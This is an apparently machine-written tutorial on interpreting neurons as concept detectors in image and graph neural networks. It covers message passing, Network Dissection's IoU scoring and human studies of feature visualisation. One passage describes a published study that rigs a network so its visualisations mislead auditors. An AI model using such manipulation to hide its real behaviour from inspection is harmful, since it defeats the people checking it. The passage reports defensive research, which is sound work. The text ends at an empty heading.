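# Neurons as concept detectors: from vision networks to graph neural networks

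## Units, concepts and message passing

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a molecule, into an output, such as a class label, by passing numbers through a series of layers. Each layer has many units, also called neurons, and each unit computes one kind of number from the layer before it. Training adjusts the network's weights until the outputs come out right, but nobody specifies what the units in the middle should compute. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have reported that some of these units correspond to things a person can name. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a unit that detects table lamps in a network trained only to distinguish kinds of places. *Global Concept-Based Interpretability for Graph Neural Networks via Neuron Analysis* (Xuanyuan, Barbiero and colleagues, 2022) extends the idea to graph neural networks, which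 process data made of nodes and links, such as molecules and discussion threads. It reports units that respond to particular chemical groups or to users with many replies.

The procedure comes from neuroscience. In *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe*, Rey, Ison and colleagues (2014) describe a brain cell that responded to seven pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston and to none of 80 pictures of other people, animals and landmarks. In *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep*, Niediek, Reber and colleagues (2026) recorded 1,415 units in epilepsy patients and found 314 that responded to exactly one of the pictures shown, 86 of which also responded to the written name. They add that any of the silent units might also have responded to a single picture if the right one had been in the set. The same concern applies to artificial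 units.

### A unit in an image network

An image enters the network as a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue. A unit in a convolutional layer (the standard building block of image networks in the 2010s) has a small block of weights called a filter, say three positions wide and three high. The layer places the filter over one patch of the grid, multiplies each weight by the value beneath it, adds up the products and sets any negative total to zero, a step called ReLU. It then moves the filter one position and repeats the calculation with the same weights until the filter has covered the grid.

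Take a five-by-five black-and-white image whose two left columns are black (0) and whose other three are white (1). Let a three-by-three filter have −1 down its left column, 0 down the middle and +1 down the right. The filter fits in three positions across and three down, so it produces a three-by-three grid, called the unit's activation map. Every row of the map is 3, 3, 0. The values are high where the image changes from dark to bright, left to right, and zero where it is uniform. A unit produces a map rather than a single number because it applies the same weights at every position. The fifth convolutional layer of AlexNet, a well-known image classifier, has 256 units, so it produces 256 maps for each image.

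The value at one position of a map depends only on one patch of the input, called the unit's receptive field at that position. In the example, this patch measures three by three pixels. A second layer of the same kind takes in a three-by-three block of first-layer values, covering five by five pixels, and a third layer covers seven by seven. Layers that move the filter in larger steps widen the patch faster. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recount an early finding consistent with this growth: units in the first layers detected edges, and units in deeper layers responded to increasingly complex patterns. Wide receptive fields also make the maps of deep layers harder to read, because a high value means that something in the patch activated the unit, and the patch may contain a lamp, the table under it and most of the wall.

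### A unit in a graph network

A graph consists of nodes and the edges that join them: atoms and bonds, say, or users and replies. It has no rows and columns, and one node may have a single neighbour while another has fifty. A filter with a fixed weight for "the pixel to the upper left" has nothing to attach to here. Message-passing networks get round this by applying the same function to every neighbour and adding up the results. Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry*, showed that at least eight earlier models fit one scheme, in which every node $v$ has a list of numbers $h_v$, its state, and each layer updates the state in two steps:

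$$m_v = \sum_{u \in N(v)} M(h_v, h_u, e_{uv}), \qquad h_v^{\text{new}} = U(h_v, m_v).$$

Here $N(v)$ is the set of neighbours of $v$, and $e_{uv}$ describes the edge between $u$ and $v$, such as a single or double bond. $M$ computes a message from each neighbour, and $U$ combines the sum of these messages with the node's own state. $M$ and $U$ use the same weights at every node, much as a convolutional filter uses the same weights at every position in an image.

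A simple case ignores the edge descriptions and uses each neighbour's state as the message:

$$h_v^{\text{new}} = \text{ReLU}\Big(W\big(h_v + \sum_{u \in N(v)} h_u\big) + b\Big),$$

where $W$ and $b$ are the weights and constants that training sets. Consider four atoms in a chain: carbon, oxygen, carbon, oxygen. Each atom starts with two numbers, (1, 0) for carbon and (0, 1) for oxygen. Let the layer have two units. Unit p takes the first entry of the sum and subtracts 1, unit q takes the second entry as it stands, and both set negative results to zero.

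| Node | Atom | Neighbours | Own state plus neighbours' states | Unit p | Unit q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | carbon | 2 | (1, 0) + (0, 1) = (1, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | oxygen | 1 and 3 | (0, 1) + (1, 0) + (1, 0) = (2, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | carbon | 2 and 4 | (1, 0) + (0, 1) + (0, 1) = (1, 2) | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | oxygen | 3 | (0, 1) + (1, 0) = (1, 1) | 0 | 1 |

The last two columns are activation maps, with one value per node instead of one per position as in an image network. Unit p fires only at node 2, the only atom with two carbon neighbours. A node's state depends on its direct neighbours after one layer, and on everything within $k$ steps after $k$ layers. This region is the graph equivalent of a receptive field.

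To classify the whole molecule, the network combines the four node states into one list of numbers that does not depend on how the atoms are numbered, a step called pooling. Summing over the nodes gives 1 for unit p and 5 for unit q. The mean would give 0.25 and 1.25, and the maximum 1 and 2. A final set of weights turns the pooled values into class scores. If the score for "toxic" is 4p − 0.5q and the score for "harmless" is −2p + 0.5q, sum pooling gives scores of 1.5 and 0.5, and the network classifies the molecule as toxic. The networks that Xuanyuan and colleagues studied have this structure, with two or three message-passing layers of 64 units, sum pooling, and a single layer of weights that produces two class scores.

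### GIN and GCN

Two kinds of message-passing layer come up again and again in this work, and they differ in how they add up the neighbours. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?*, asked which way of combining neighbours throws the least away. An average keeps only proportions, so two carbons and two oxygens give the same result as one of each. A maximum keeps only which kinds occur. A sum can preserve the full count, and on that basis they designed the Graph Isomorphism Network, or GIN:

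$$h_v^{\text{new}} = \text{MLP}\Big((1+\varepsilon)\, h_v + \sum_{u \in N(v)} h_u\Big).$$

MLP is a small neural network applied to each node separately, and ε is a number either fixed by the designer or learned during training. *Alleviating Limited Effectiveness and Multi-Class Collapse in Deep Graph-level Clustering* (2026) still uses this rule, with sum pooling.

The four-atom chain shows why the ε is there. The rule in the table has no ε and adds a node's own state as if the node were one more of its neighbours. An oxygen between two carbons gets the sum (2, 1). A carbon between a carbon and an oxygen gets the same sum, though it has only one carbon neighbour. Unit p would fire on both, so "atom with two carbon neighbours" is the wrong label for it, although nothing in this molecule reveals the mistake. With ε = 0.5 the sums become (2, 1.5) and (2.5, 1), which the small network that follows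 can distinguish.

The older layer is the graph convolutional network, or GCN, which Kipf and Welling (2016) introduced in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*. It also sums over the node and its neighbours, but it divides each term by a factor that depends on how well connected the two nodes are:

$$h_v^{\text{new}} = \text{ReLU}\Big(W \sum_{u \in N(v) \cup \{v\}} \frac{h_u}{\sqrt{d_v d_u}}\Big),$$

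where $d_v$ is the number of neighbours of $v$ plus one, for the node itself. At node 2 of the chain the sum (2, 1) shrinks to about (0.74, 0.33). Xu and colleagues describe GCN as taking a plain average, which is close, but the difference matters for anyone looking for units that respond to the number of neighbours. Imagine a hub with ten neighbours that have no other links, and give every node the value 1. A plain average yields 1 everywhere, so the hub would not stand out. Kipf and Welling's formula gives about 2.2 at the hub and 0.7 at each of the others. A GCN unit can respond to a node's number of neighbours even when all nodes start out identical.

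Xu and colleagues proved that no network of this family, including GIN, can separate two graphs that the Weisfeiler–Lehman test fails to separate. The test, which dates from the 1960s, repeatedly relabels each node according to its neighbours' labels. A similar limit applies to single nodes. For example, a three-layer GIN with atom types as its only features cannot distinguish a carbon in a bare ring of six carbons from the middle carbon of a straight chain of seven. Each has two carbon neighbours, those have one further carbon neighbour each, and so on out to three steps, so every unit in the network has the same value at both atoms. A unit that seems to detect carbon rings may do so only because the data contain few long chains.

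### Concepts as masks

Comparing a unit with a concept requires representing the concept in the same form as the activation map, as a mask that assigns a yes or no to every pixel or node. The mask for "lamp" marks the pixels that belong to a lamp. One pixel can fall under several masks. In the labelled images that Bau and colleagues assembled, a pixel on a black cat's leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black". Some properties, such as a texture or a type of scene, belong to a whole image, and their masks cover all of it.

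The simplest concepts on graphs describe a node and its neighbours. *Superposition in Graph Neural Networks* (Pertl, Xuanyuan and Liò, 2025) uses two families of these concepts, "is of type t" and "is next to a node of type t". In the four-atom chain, the mask for "is next to an oxygen" is yes, no, yes, no.

Xuanyuan and colleagues count a pattern of yes and no as a concept only if it has a description in ordinary language from which a person could predict the mask on any graph, knowing nothing else. "Nodes with exactly one neighbour" meets this requirement. The requirement is reasonable but fairly loose, since a long enough description can pick out almost anything. Two concepts that meet it may also be indistinguishable in the data. In the chain, "is an oxygen" and "is next to a carbon" have the same mask (no, yes, no, yes), so a unit that matches one matches the other equally well. Only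 other molecules in which carbons sit next to carbons could show which label fits the unit.

### Three things "detects" can mean

Saying that a unit detects lamps could mean that it fires on lamps, that it fires on little else, or that the network uses it for lamps. In ordinary speech, "detects" suggests all three, but any one can be true without the other two.

Suppose a network sorts photographs of rooms into those with a lamp and those without, and one of its units is a hypothetical unit 40. The test set has 100 photographs with a lamp and 900 without. The unit "fires" when its activation exceeds some threshold anywhere in the picture. Here are three ways it might behave.

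| What unit 40 responds to | Fires on lamp photos (of 100) | Fires on other photos (of 900) | Correct answers lost when the unit is set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| any bright patch | 95 | 600 | 0 |
| red lampshades | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| daylight through a window | 5 | 500 | 120 |

The bright-patch unit fires on nearly every lamp, but it fires mostly on other things, and later layers give it no weight. The red-lampshade unit fires on only one of the 900 photographs without a lamp, but it misses 95 lamps in 100, and later layers give it no weight either. The daylight unit rarely fires on lamps and fires on many other things, so someone looking at the pictures that activate it would not call it a lamp detector. Yet the network needs it to classify lamps correctly, because a strong negative weight in a later layer makes daylight count against the answer "lamp". When the unit is set to zero, the network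 starts classifying bright windows as lamps.

The usual definitions of a concept detector are based on how well a unit's firing coincides with a concept, not on how the rest of the network uses the unit. Bau and colleagues count a unit as a detector when the overlap between its thresholded activation map and the concept mask, measured by intersection over union, exceeds a fixed threshold. For a lamp detector, this score drops both when the unit misses lamps and when it fires elsewhere. Xuanyuan and colleagues describe a stricter ideal, in which the mask and thresholded activations nearly agree at every node of every graph, but they call this unrealistic and settle for a good match on average.

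It is easier to check whether a graph network uses a unit, because only pooling and one layer of weights stand between the last units and the output. Unit p in the four-atom example adds 4 to the score for "toxic" and subtracts 2 from the score for "harmless", so it affects the outcome. If both weights were 4, it would raise both scores equally and could never change which class won, even though it would still detect atoms with two carbon neighbours. Xuanyuan and colleagues found something similar in a network that sorts film-industry graphs into romance and action, where some units respond to nodes with many neighbours and have positive weights for both genres. A unit in the middle of an image network affects the output only through several further layers, so its influence is much harder to read off the weights. Researchers usually resort to ablation for these units, setting a unit's output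 to zero and checking what the network can no longer do.

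## Looking at the images that excite a unit

Researchers have to suspect that a unit is related to lamps before they can score or ablate it as a lamp detector. The oldest way to find such a connection is to run many images through the network and look at the ones that activate the unit most strongly. *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2014) turned this into a procedure and applied it to a network with AlexNet's design, trained to sort 2.4 million photographs into 205 kinds of places. The training labels named only the place in each photograph, not the objects in it.

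They first ran about 200,000 images through the network and kept the images that activated each unit most. To find which part of an image was responsible, they made about 5,000 copies of it, each with an 11-by-11-pixel patch covering a different spot, and recorded how much the unit's activation changed. In the last convolutional stage, the regions where covering the image made a large difference averaged 72 pixels across, while the receptive field is 195 pixels across, so a unit effectively depends on about a seventh of the area it could depend on. If a face or a hat alone would be enough to make a unit fire, covering one of them changes the activation little, so the method misses both.

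In the last step, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, named the regions. They saw the top 60 images for a unit with the responsible regions highlighted. They wrote down what the regions had in common, marked those that did not fit, and classified the theme on a scale from simple colours to whole scenes. A unit's precision is the share of its 60 images that fitted the name. About 60% of the units in each layer had a precision above 75%.

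Of the 256 units in the last convolutional stage, 141 were object detectors. Fifteen fired on buildings, nine on people and six on lamps, each on a different type. In a network of the same design trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 kinds of object, 15 units fired on dogs and several more on parts of dogs. Zhou and colleagues also examined why the scene network detected some objects and not others. The number of units per object correlated at 0.54 with how common the object was in a set of labelled scenes, and at 0.84 with how often it was the most useful object for telling one kind of place from another. Detectors seem to form for objects that help with the task, though a correlation can't prove that this is why they form.

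This precision score covers only the 60 images on which the unit fired most strongly. A unit that fires on red lampshades but misses every other lamp would get a perfect score as a lamp detector. So would a unit that fires most strongly on lamps and slightly less strongly on thousands of windows. Zhou and colleagues then tested their object units on scenes with every object outlined, where many did well, and *Network Dissection* later based its whole method on that kind of comparison.

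### Faces, cats and Spider-Man

The scene network was trained with labels, but Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) had already trained a network without them in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*. They used single frames from 10 million YouTube videos and trained the network only to reproduce each frame from its units' activations while keeping those activations sparse. They then tested each unit on 37,000 images, 13,026 of them faces, to see how well a threshold on its activation separated faces from everything else.

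The best unit classified 81.7% of the images correctly. Answering "no face" every time already gets 64.8%, and the best of 100,000 random image patches, used as a template, gets 74%. But the faces in the training data clearly mattered. When the researchers removed the frames in which a face-detection program found a face and trained again, the best unit fell to 72.5%. The best units for cat faces and human bodies reached 74.8% and 76.7%, again compared with 64.8% for guessing. Le and colleagues also looked at the 48 test images that activated the face unit most strongly, and took them as confirmation that the unit had learned the concept of a face. But the test set contained 13,026 faces, so a unit's top 48 images could all be faces even if it misclassified nearly one image in five.

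The most striking units found by looking at images come from CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained to match images with their captions. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) describes a unit that fires on photographs of spiders and of someone in a Spider-Man costume, on comic-book drawings of the character, and on a picture of the word "spider". The paper contrasts it with a unit in Inception V1, an older image classifier also known as GoogLeNet, which responds to photographs of faces but not significantly to drawings of them. Goh and colleagues compared CLIP's units to brain cells such as the one that responds to Jennifer Aniston. They found no unit for Aniston herself, but they found one for the television series *Friends* that fires for her.

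OpenAI calls most units in this version of CLIP "readily interpretable", a judgement based on inspection rather than a threshold like Zhou's 75%. There is better evidence for the label of one unit, which seemed to stand for finance and responded to both piggy banks and the string "$$$". The label let the researchers predict a mistake nobody would otherwise have expected: they made the model classify a dog as a piggy bank by writing dollar signs on the picture, although this presumably changes many other units too. Their failure to find a San Francisco unit is at least as informative, because CLIP can often recognise that a photograph comes from San Francisco. They suspected that the information lies in a direction (a weighted combination of many units) or in some more complicated form, which looking at units one at a time would not reveal.

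### Synthesising an image

Photographs have a built-in ambiguity. If nearly every lamp in the collection stands on a table, the top images cannot show which of the two drives the unit. Feature visualisation tries to get round this by constructing an image from scratch. The algorithm starts from random noise $x$, computes the unit's activation $a(x)$, usually averaged over its activation map, and works out for every pixel how much a small change there would raise the activation. These numbers together are the gradient. The algorithm moves each pixel a small step in the direction the gradient gives, and repeats:

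$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\, \nabla_x a(x),$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step.

If we apply the earlier edge filter, with columns of −1, 0 and +1, to a single three-by-three patch, the gradient equals the filter as long as the total is positive. Each step therefore darkens the left column, brightens the right one and leaves the middle unchanged. More contrast always means more activation, so the difference between the outer columns grows without limit. The middle column keeps its random starting values, which don't affect the activation. Le and colleagues, who used an early version of the technique on their face unit, fixed the overall size of the image at $\|x\| = 1$. With this constraint, the patch settles at −0.41 on the left, 0 in the middle and 0.41 on the right, which is a clean edge.

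For units in deep layers, a size limit isn't enough. Plain gradient ascent tends to end in adversarial patterns, which are masses of tiny pixel changes that look like noise but produce a huge activation. Researchers therefore add regularisation, extra rules that steer the search away from these patterns. A common rule shifts and rotates the image at random between steps, so only patterns that survive small movements build up. The results often contain recognisable eyes, fur or wheels. But people chose the rules partly because the results looked good, and Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, asked whether such images still show what the network responds to.

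### What people can predict from the pictures

One experiment tested whether synthetic images and photographs help people predict a unit's behaviour. Participants saw images that produced very high and very low activations in a unit of Inception V1, then chose which of two new photographs activated it strongly. They were correct 82% of the time after seeing synthetic images and 92% after seeing photographs, which had been intended as a simple baseline. Guessing would give 50%. Experts did no better than lay participants, and units that other researchers had hand-picked for their clear visualisations were not significantly easier than random ones. Testing on new photographs may have favoured photographs as references, but such networks normally process photographs.

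*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) tested whether synthetic images help people tell which part of a picture matters to a unit. Participants saw two copies of a photograph that strongly activated a unit. In one, a square covered the part whose loss reduced the activation most; in the other, the square was where it reduced the activation least. Participants had to pick the copy that still activated the unit more. With no reference images, they were right 60% of the time, probably because the main object in a photograph is a good guess. Synthetic images raised this to about 67%. Natural photographs and other alternatives did equally well, although synthetic images ought to have the advantage in this task. So people often could not tell which part of a dog a unit responds to, even when they could tell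 that it responds to dogs.

Both experiments used a single network from 2014. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) repeated the two-photograph task on 767 units from nine models. It found that larger models did not have clearer units, even though a layer with more units could use each one for fewer purposes. The models ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, to one with 89 million, and their training sets ranged from about a million images to 400 million. Accuracy with natural reference images was about 80% for every model. It was no higher for any model than for GoogLeNet, and slightly lower for the newest designs. Photographs helped more than synthetic images in all nine models.

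These figures all come from the easiest version of the task, which uses test photographs from the two extremes of a unit's range. Borowski and colleagues had already warned that extreme images could miss a feature that brings a unit to, say, 70% of its maximum. In the 2023 study, Zimmermann and colleagues tried test photographs from slightly further in, at the 99th percentile, where one image in a hundred still activates the unit more strongly. Accuracy dropped sharply on both models they tried, and with synthetic references it was close to chance. It fell further at the 95th and 85th percentiles. The distributions of activations tapered off smoothly, without a separate peak at the top, so they gave no sign that units do something different below full strength. If units did, the references would no longer apply. Goh and colleagues, however, note that some CLIP units do change behaviour between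 medium and strong activations. Either way, a name based on the top images is a guess when applied to the much larger number of images that activate the unit moderately.

### Visualisations that show the wrong thing

A synthetic image could also be wrong about the top of the range. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed this by building units whose visualisations have nothing to do with their behaviour on photographs. They took one unit F from the last layer of Inception V1 that responds to feathers and another, D, that responds to doughnuts. Then they trained a small classifier E to output 1 for photographs and 0 for the images that arise during feature visualisation, which is easy because these begin as noise and never look natural. With a very large constant $k$, the wiring amounts to

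$$B = \text{ReLU}(D - kE), \quad C = \text{ReLU}(F - k(1-E)), \quad A = \text{ReLU}(B + C).$$

On a photograph, $E = 1$ forces B to zero, and A has the same value as the feather unit. During visualisation, $E = 0$ forces C to zero, and A has the same value as the doughnut unit. Visualising A therefore produces a doughnut, though no photograph of a doughnut activates it. Geirhos and colleagues made this change to every unit in the last layer, which lowered the network's ImageNet accuracy from 69.1% to 68.7%. With a second method, which needs no classifier, they gave all 512 units in one layer of another network nearly the same visualisation without changing that network's accuracy.

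This requires someone to tamper with the network, so it is mainly a warning to auditors who receive a model from a company with something to hide. The check on an unmodified network matters more for ordinary research. If the synthetic image for "cat" shows what makes the network recognise cats, it should activate much the same units as photographs of cats do. But in the first two thirds of Inception V1's layers, its activations were about as different from those for cat photographs as those for photographs of another class. They became more similar only in the last third. The check covers only one network and one visualisation method.

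Geirhos and colleagues also proved that without strong assumptions about a unit, its maximum and minimum guarantee nothing about the values in between. Two units might both reach 10 on the same picture of a lamp and 0 on the same black frame, and so have identical visualisations, while one has a value of 9 on every window and the other a value of 1. This worst-case result is compatible with the 82% that Borowski's participants achieved, because visualisations of trained networks can be informative even if nothing guarantees that they are. *Don't trust your eyes* recommends using visualisations for exploring and not for confirming, which seems about right.

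### Measurements on newer networks

The 2023 finding on scale needs a correction. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, repeated the two-photograph task on two of the nine models, but replaced the strongly activating references with images from the middle of the unit's range, which reveal almost nothing about what the unit responds to. Accuracy should have fallen to 50%, but it was 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, apparently because participants could rule out the photograph that resembled the weakly activating references. Subtracting these baselines turns ResNet-50's lead of 83% to 80% into a deficit of three or four points. Nobody has measured the baseline for the other seven models, so their ranking is uncertain. The advantage of photographs over synthetic images seems more reliable, because Borowski's participants also did better with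 photographs (73% against 65%) when they saw one strongly activating image and no weakly activating ones.

Colin and colleagues replaced the two-photograph task with one that tested whether people could locate a response. Participants saw a synthetic image and nine top photographs with the responsible regions marked, then clicked where they expected the response in a new photograph. The six networks were vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and exchange information between all of them. Two were trained on labelled categories, and four were foundation models, trained on broader data to serve many purposes. On a scale where 50 is chance, the larger of the two label-trained networks scored 86. The foundation models, all about as large, scored between 71 and about 80. Accuracy on standard vision tasks did not predict the scores, though with six networks only a very strong relationship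 would have shown up. How tightly the responses concentrated in one part of the image did predict them. In 2023 Zimmermann and colleagues had looked for a similar pattern among single units and found none.

That discrepancy may come from what the participants were looking at. Colin and colleagues tested directions found by sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. They chose these because single units often respond to several unrelated things. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) supports this choice. Its raters, who did not know which was which, found such directions easier to interpret than single units in every layer of three vision transformers. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports a version of the covered-patch task for single units, with 174 people and a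 newer visualisation method. Both the visualisation method and the network affected how often people chose correctly. The study used only output-layer units, each of which stands for a known class, so it does not show whether newer methods help with units in intermediate layers.

Colin and colleagues also asked people to describe the directions in words and to rate their confidence from 1 to 5. Confidence was highest, at 3.68, for DINOv2, the network on which people were worst at predicting where the response would occur.

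## Scoring a unit against labelled images

To study units through their top images, a person has to inspect every unit, and sees only the images that activate it most. Network Dissection, which Bau and colleagues introduced in 2017, replaces this inspection with a calculation. It runs a large set of images with pixel-level labels through the network, then measures how much the area where each unit fires overlaps with the area each concept covers. The network needs no further training.

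### The Broden images

A unit may respond to anything from a colour to a whole scene, so the probe set needs labels at all these levels. Bau and colleagues built such a set, Broden (short for "broadly and densely labeled"), by merging five existing image collections. It has about 63,000 images and 1,197 concepts in six categories.

| Category | Concepts | Average number of images per concept | What a mask covers |
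|---|---|---|---|
| colour | 11 | 59,250 | individual pixels |
| material | 32 | 1,703 | outlined regions |
| part | 234 | 854 | outlined regions |
| object | 584 | 491 | outlined regions |
| texture | 47 | 140 | the whole image |
| scene | 468 | 38 | the whole image |

The category counts add up to more than 1,197, presumably because some words belong to two categories. When merging the collections, the researchers replaced synonyms with a single English word, ignored position words such as "left", and dropped labels with fewer than ten images. These choices limit what the method can find, so a unit that fires only on left front legs can at best get the label "leg".

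### From activation map to score

The first step decides when a unit fires. For each unit $k$, the method collects the activations $a_k$ at every position of every image and sets a threshold $T_k$ such that

$$P(a_k > T_k) = 0.005.$$

If the unit's map has 13 by 13 positions, the 63,000 images give about 10.6 million values. The unit fires at the highest 53,000 of them, which is less than one position per image on average. Each unit gets its own threshold because a value of 5 may be high for one unit and low for another. All units therefore fire at 0.5% of positions, including those that respond to nothing in particular. A grass unit that responds to whole meadows is also counted as firing only at the strongest 0.5% of its values.

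Next, the method stretches the activation map to the size of the concept mask and fills the gaps by bilinear interpolation, so the values change evenly from one original position to the next. If two neighbouring positions lie 16 pixels apart and have the values 2 and 6, the pixel halfway between them gets a 4. With a threshold of 5, the unit fires from the twelfth pixel onwards. Applying the threshold to every pixel gives a yes/no mask $M_k(x)$ for each image $x$, although the fine detail at its edges is only an estimate.

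The score compares this mask with the concept mask $L_c(x)$:

$$\text{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}.$$

The numerator counts the positions where unit and concept are both present, and the denominator counts those where at least one is. If the unit fires at 20 positions of an image, a lamp covers 50, and 14 positions belong to both, the union has 20 + 50 − 14 = 56 positions and the score is 14/56 = 0.25. A second image has no lamp, but the unit fires at 24 positions. This raises the union to 80 and lowers the score to 14/80 = 0.175. In a third image, a lamp covers 20 positions and the unit doesn't fire, which lowers the score to 14/100 = 0.14. Because the formula adds up the counts before dividing, one large lamp affects the score more than several small ones.

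The sums leave out images that have no label in the concept's category. A photograph from the texture collection, for example, has no object outlines, so including it would count a unit's correct response to a lamp in it as an error.

A unit counts as a detector if its IoU with a concept exceeds 0.04. If several concepts pass, its label is the one with the highest score. To compare layers and networks, Bau and colleagues count the different labels in a layer, which they call the number of unique detectors. A layer with fifteen units for buildings and one for lamps has two unique detectors.

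### The ceiling on the score

An overlap of 0.04 sounds like almost nothing, but the fixed threshold rules out high scores for many concepts. Say a unit fires at 0.5% of positions and the concept covers 5%. Even if the unit never fires outside the concept, the intersection is 0.5% of positions and the union is 5%, so the IoU is at most 0.1. In general, for a unit that fires at a share $f$ of positions and a concept that covers a share $c$,

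$$\text{IoU} \le \frac{\min(f, c)}{\max(f, c)}.$$

The same arithmetic shows how accurate a unit has to be to reach 0.04. If the unit's firing and the concept overlap at a share $i$ of positions, then $i/(f + c - i) = 0.04$, so $i = 0.04\,(f+c)/1.04$. For a unit that fires at 0.5% of positions, this gives the following values.

| Share of positions the concept covers | Highest possible IoU | Share of the unit's firing that must fall on the concept to reach 0.04 | The same share for a unit that fires at random |
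|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 0.04 | 100% | 12.5% |
| 5% | 0.10 | 42% | 5% |
| 0.5% | 1.00 | 7.7% | 0.5% |
| 0.05% | 0.10 | 4.2% | 0.05% |

The cut-off is therefore strict for common concepts and lenient for rare ones. If a concept covers an eighth of all positions, as walls or sky might, even a unit that fires only on that concept just reaches 0.04. If a concept covers 0.5%, a unit can pass even though 92% of its firing falls on other things. That is still about fifteen times better than chance, but few people would call the unit a detector for, say, lamps. Colours are at a particular disadvantage because eleven colour names divide up all the pixels, so the average colour covers about 9% of them and a unit can score at most 0.055 for it.

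In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, a longer version of the original paper, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) varied the share of positions at which a unit fires from 0.25% to 4%. At higher percentages, more units got labels for colours and textures. A unit for paintings and a unit for horses both became units for brown. At 0.25%, some object labels disappeared. The ceiling probably accounts for part of this pattern, since firing more often raises the maximum score for common concepts and lowers it for rare ones. The researchers chose 0.5% because it brings out specific concepts. Whether a unit counts as a horse detector or a brown detector depends partly on the researcher's choice of setting. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) still uses both 0.5% and 0.04.

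### Whether people accept the labels

Bau and colleagues had workers on Mechanical Turk check the labels. The workers saw 15 of the images that most strongly activated a unit in an AlexNet trained on scenes, with the most active patches highlighted. They then judged whether a phrase described most of the patches. Some phrases came from Network Dissection and others from people who had described the same units for the 2014 study of scene networks, but the workers did not know which were which. The comparison covers only units for which workers had already accepted a human description.

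| Layer | Units with an accepted human description | Of these, colour or texture units | Of these, object units | Human labels judged descriptive | Network Dissection labels judged descriptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 57 of 96 | 55 | 2 | 82% | 37% |
| conv2 | 126 of 256 | 98 | 22 | 76% | 56% |
| conv3 | 247 of 384 | 108 | 109 | 83% | 54% |
| conv4 | 258 of 384 | 91 | 127 | 82% | 59% |
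| conv5 | 194 of 256 | 35 | 114 | 91% | 71% |

The 71% at conv5, the last convolutional layer, is a share of 194 units, so workers accepted the method's label for about 138 of the layer's 256 units. Much of the gap between the method's labels and the human labels comes from textures. Zhou and colleagues report in the longer paper that workers accepted only 39% of the method's texture labels at conv5, compared with 75% of its object labels and 86% of its scene labels. They accepted 96% of human texture labels. Broden has only 47 textures, so the right word may often not have been available. For one conv4 unit that people had described as "horizontal lines", the method chose "crosswalk".

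The IoU is computed over the whole data set, but the workers saw only the images that activated each unit most, so this check has the same weakness as the 2014 precision score.

### Where the detectors are

Colours and textures dominate AlexNet's first two layers, and object units are most common in the last three. The order is similar in VGG-16, a similar but deeper network. According to *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), units in its last convolutional layer match 51 object classes, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. Units two layers earlier match 28 object classes, 25 parts, 9 materials and 8 colours, so the number of parts peaks slightly before the number of objects.

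Zhou and colleagues found the most unique detectors in ResNet, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet, and took this as a sign that deeper networks have more interpretable units. But the last layer of their ResNet has 2,048 units and AlexNet's has 256, and a layer with more units has more chances to match a concept. When they divided the number of unique detectors by the number of units, VGG came first. They also widened AlexNet's last convolutional layer from 256 to 768 units and removed the fully connected layers behind it. The new network had many more unique detectors and about the same accuracy, so depth alone does not explain the ranking. Widening the layer further, to 1,024 or 2,048 units, added few further concepts, so extra width does not seem to help indefinitely.

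The training task also affects which detectors form. Networks trained on scenes had more unique detectors than networks of the same design trained on ImageNet's objects, which fits the 2014 finding that detectors form for objects that help to tell places apart. Zhou and colleagues also examined 12 self-supervised networks, which train on tasks that need no human labels, such as solving jigsaw puzzles made from photographs or predicting the sound that goes with a video frame. These networks had many texture detectors but few object detectors. Other results suggest that units come to detect what the task requires. A network trained to colour in black-and-white photographs had almost no colour detectors, while some units of the sound network detected people and cars, both of which make noise. A network trained to write captions had many object detectors.

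To see when detectors form, the researchers scored the same AlexNet layer at different points in training. Object and part detectors began to appear after about 10,000 iterations. By then the network had processed about 2.6 million images (256 per iteration), slightly more than one pass through its training set. The researchers found no general tendency for units to start as texture detectors and turn into object detectors, but some units did change labels. One went from "road" to "car" and another from "road" to "airplane". The early label may have reflected the object's surroundings, since cars and airplanes often stand on something that looks like a road. Labels also changed when the researchers continued training an ImageNet-trained network on scenes. Of the 256 units, 139 kept their label, and a unit for white dogs became a unit for waterfalls.

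AlexNet had fewer object detectors and more texture detectors without dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training. Batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's activations during training, raised accuracy from 50.0% to 50.5% but substantially reduced the number of detectors. Bau and colleagues suspect that the rescaling makes it easy for the network to spread concepts over combinations of units, much as a random rotation of the layer does. This effect can't be decisive, though, because ResNet and DenseNet both use batch normalisation and still had the most detectors.

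### A low bar and many unmatched concepts

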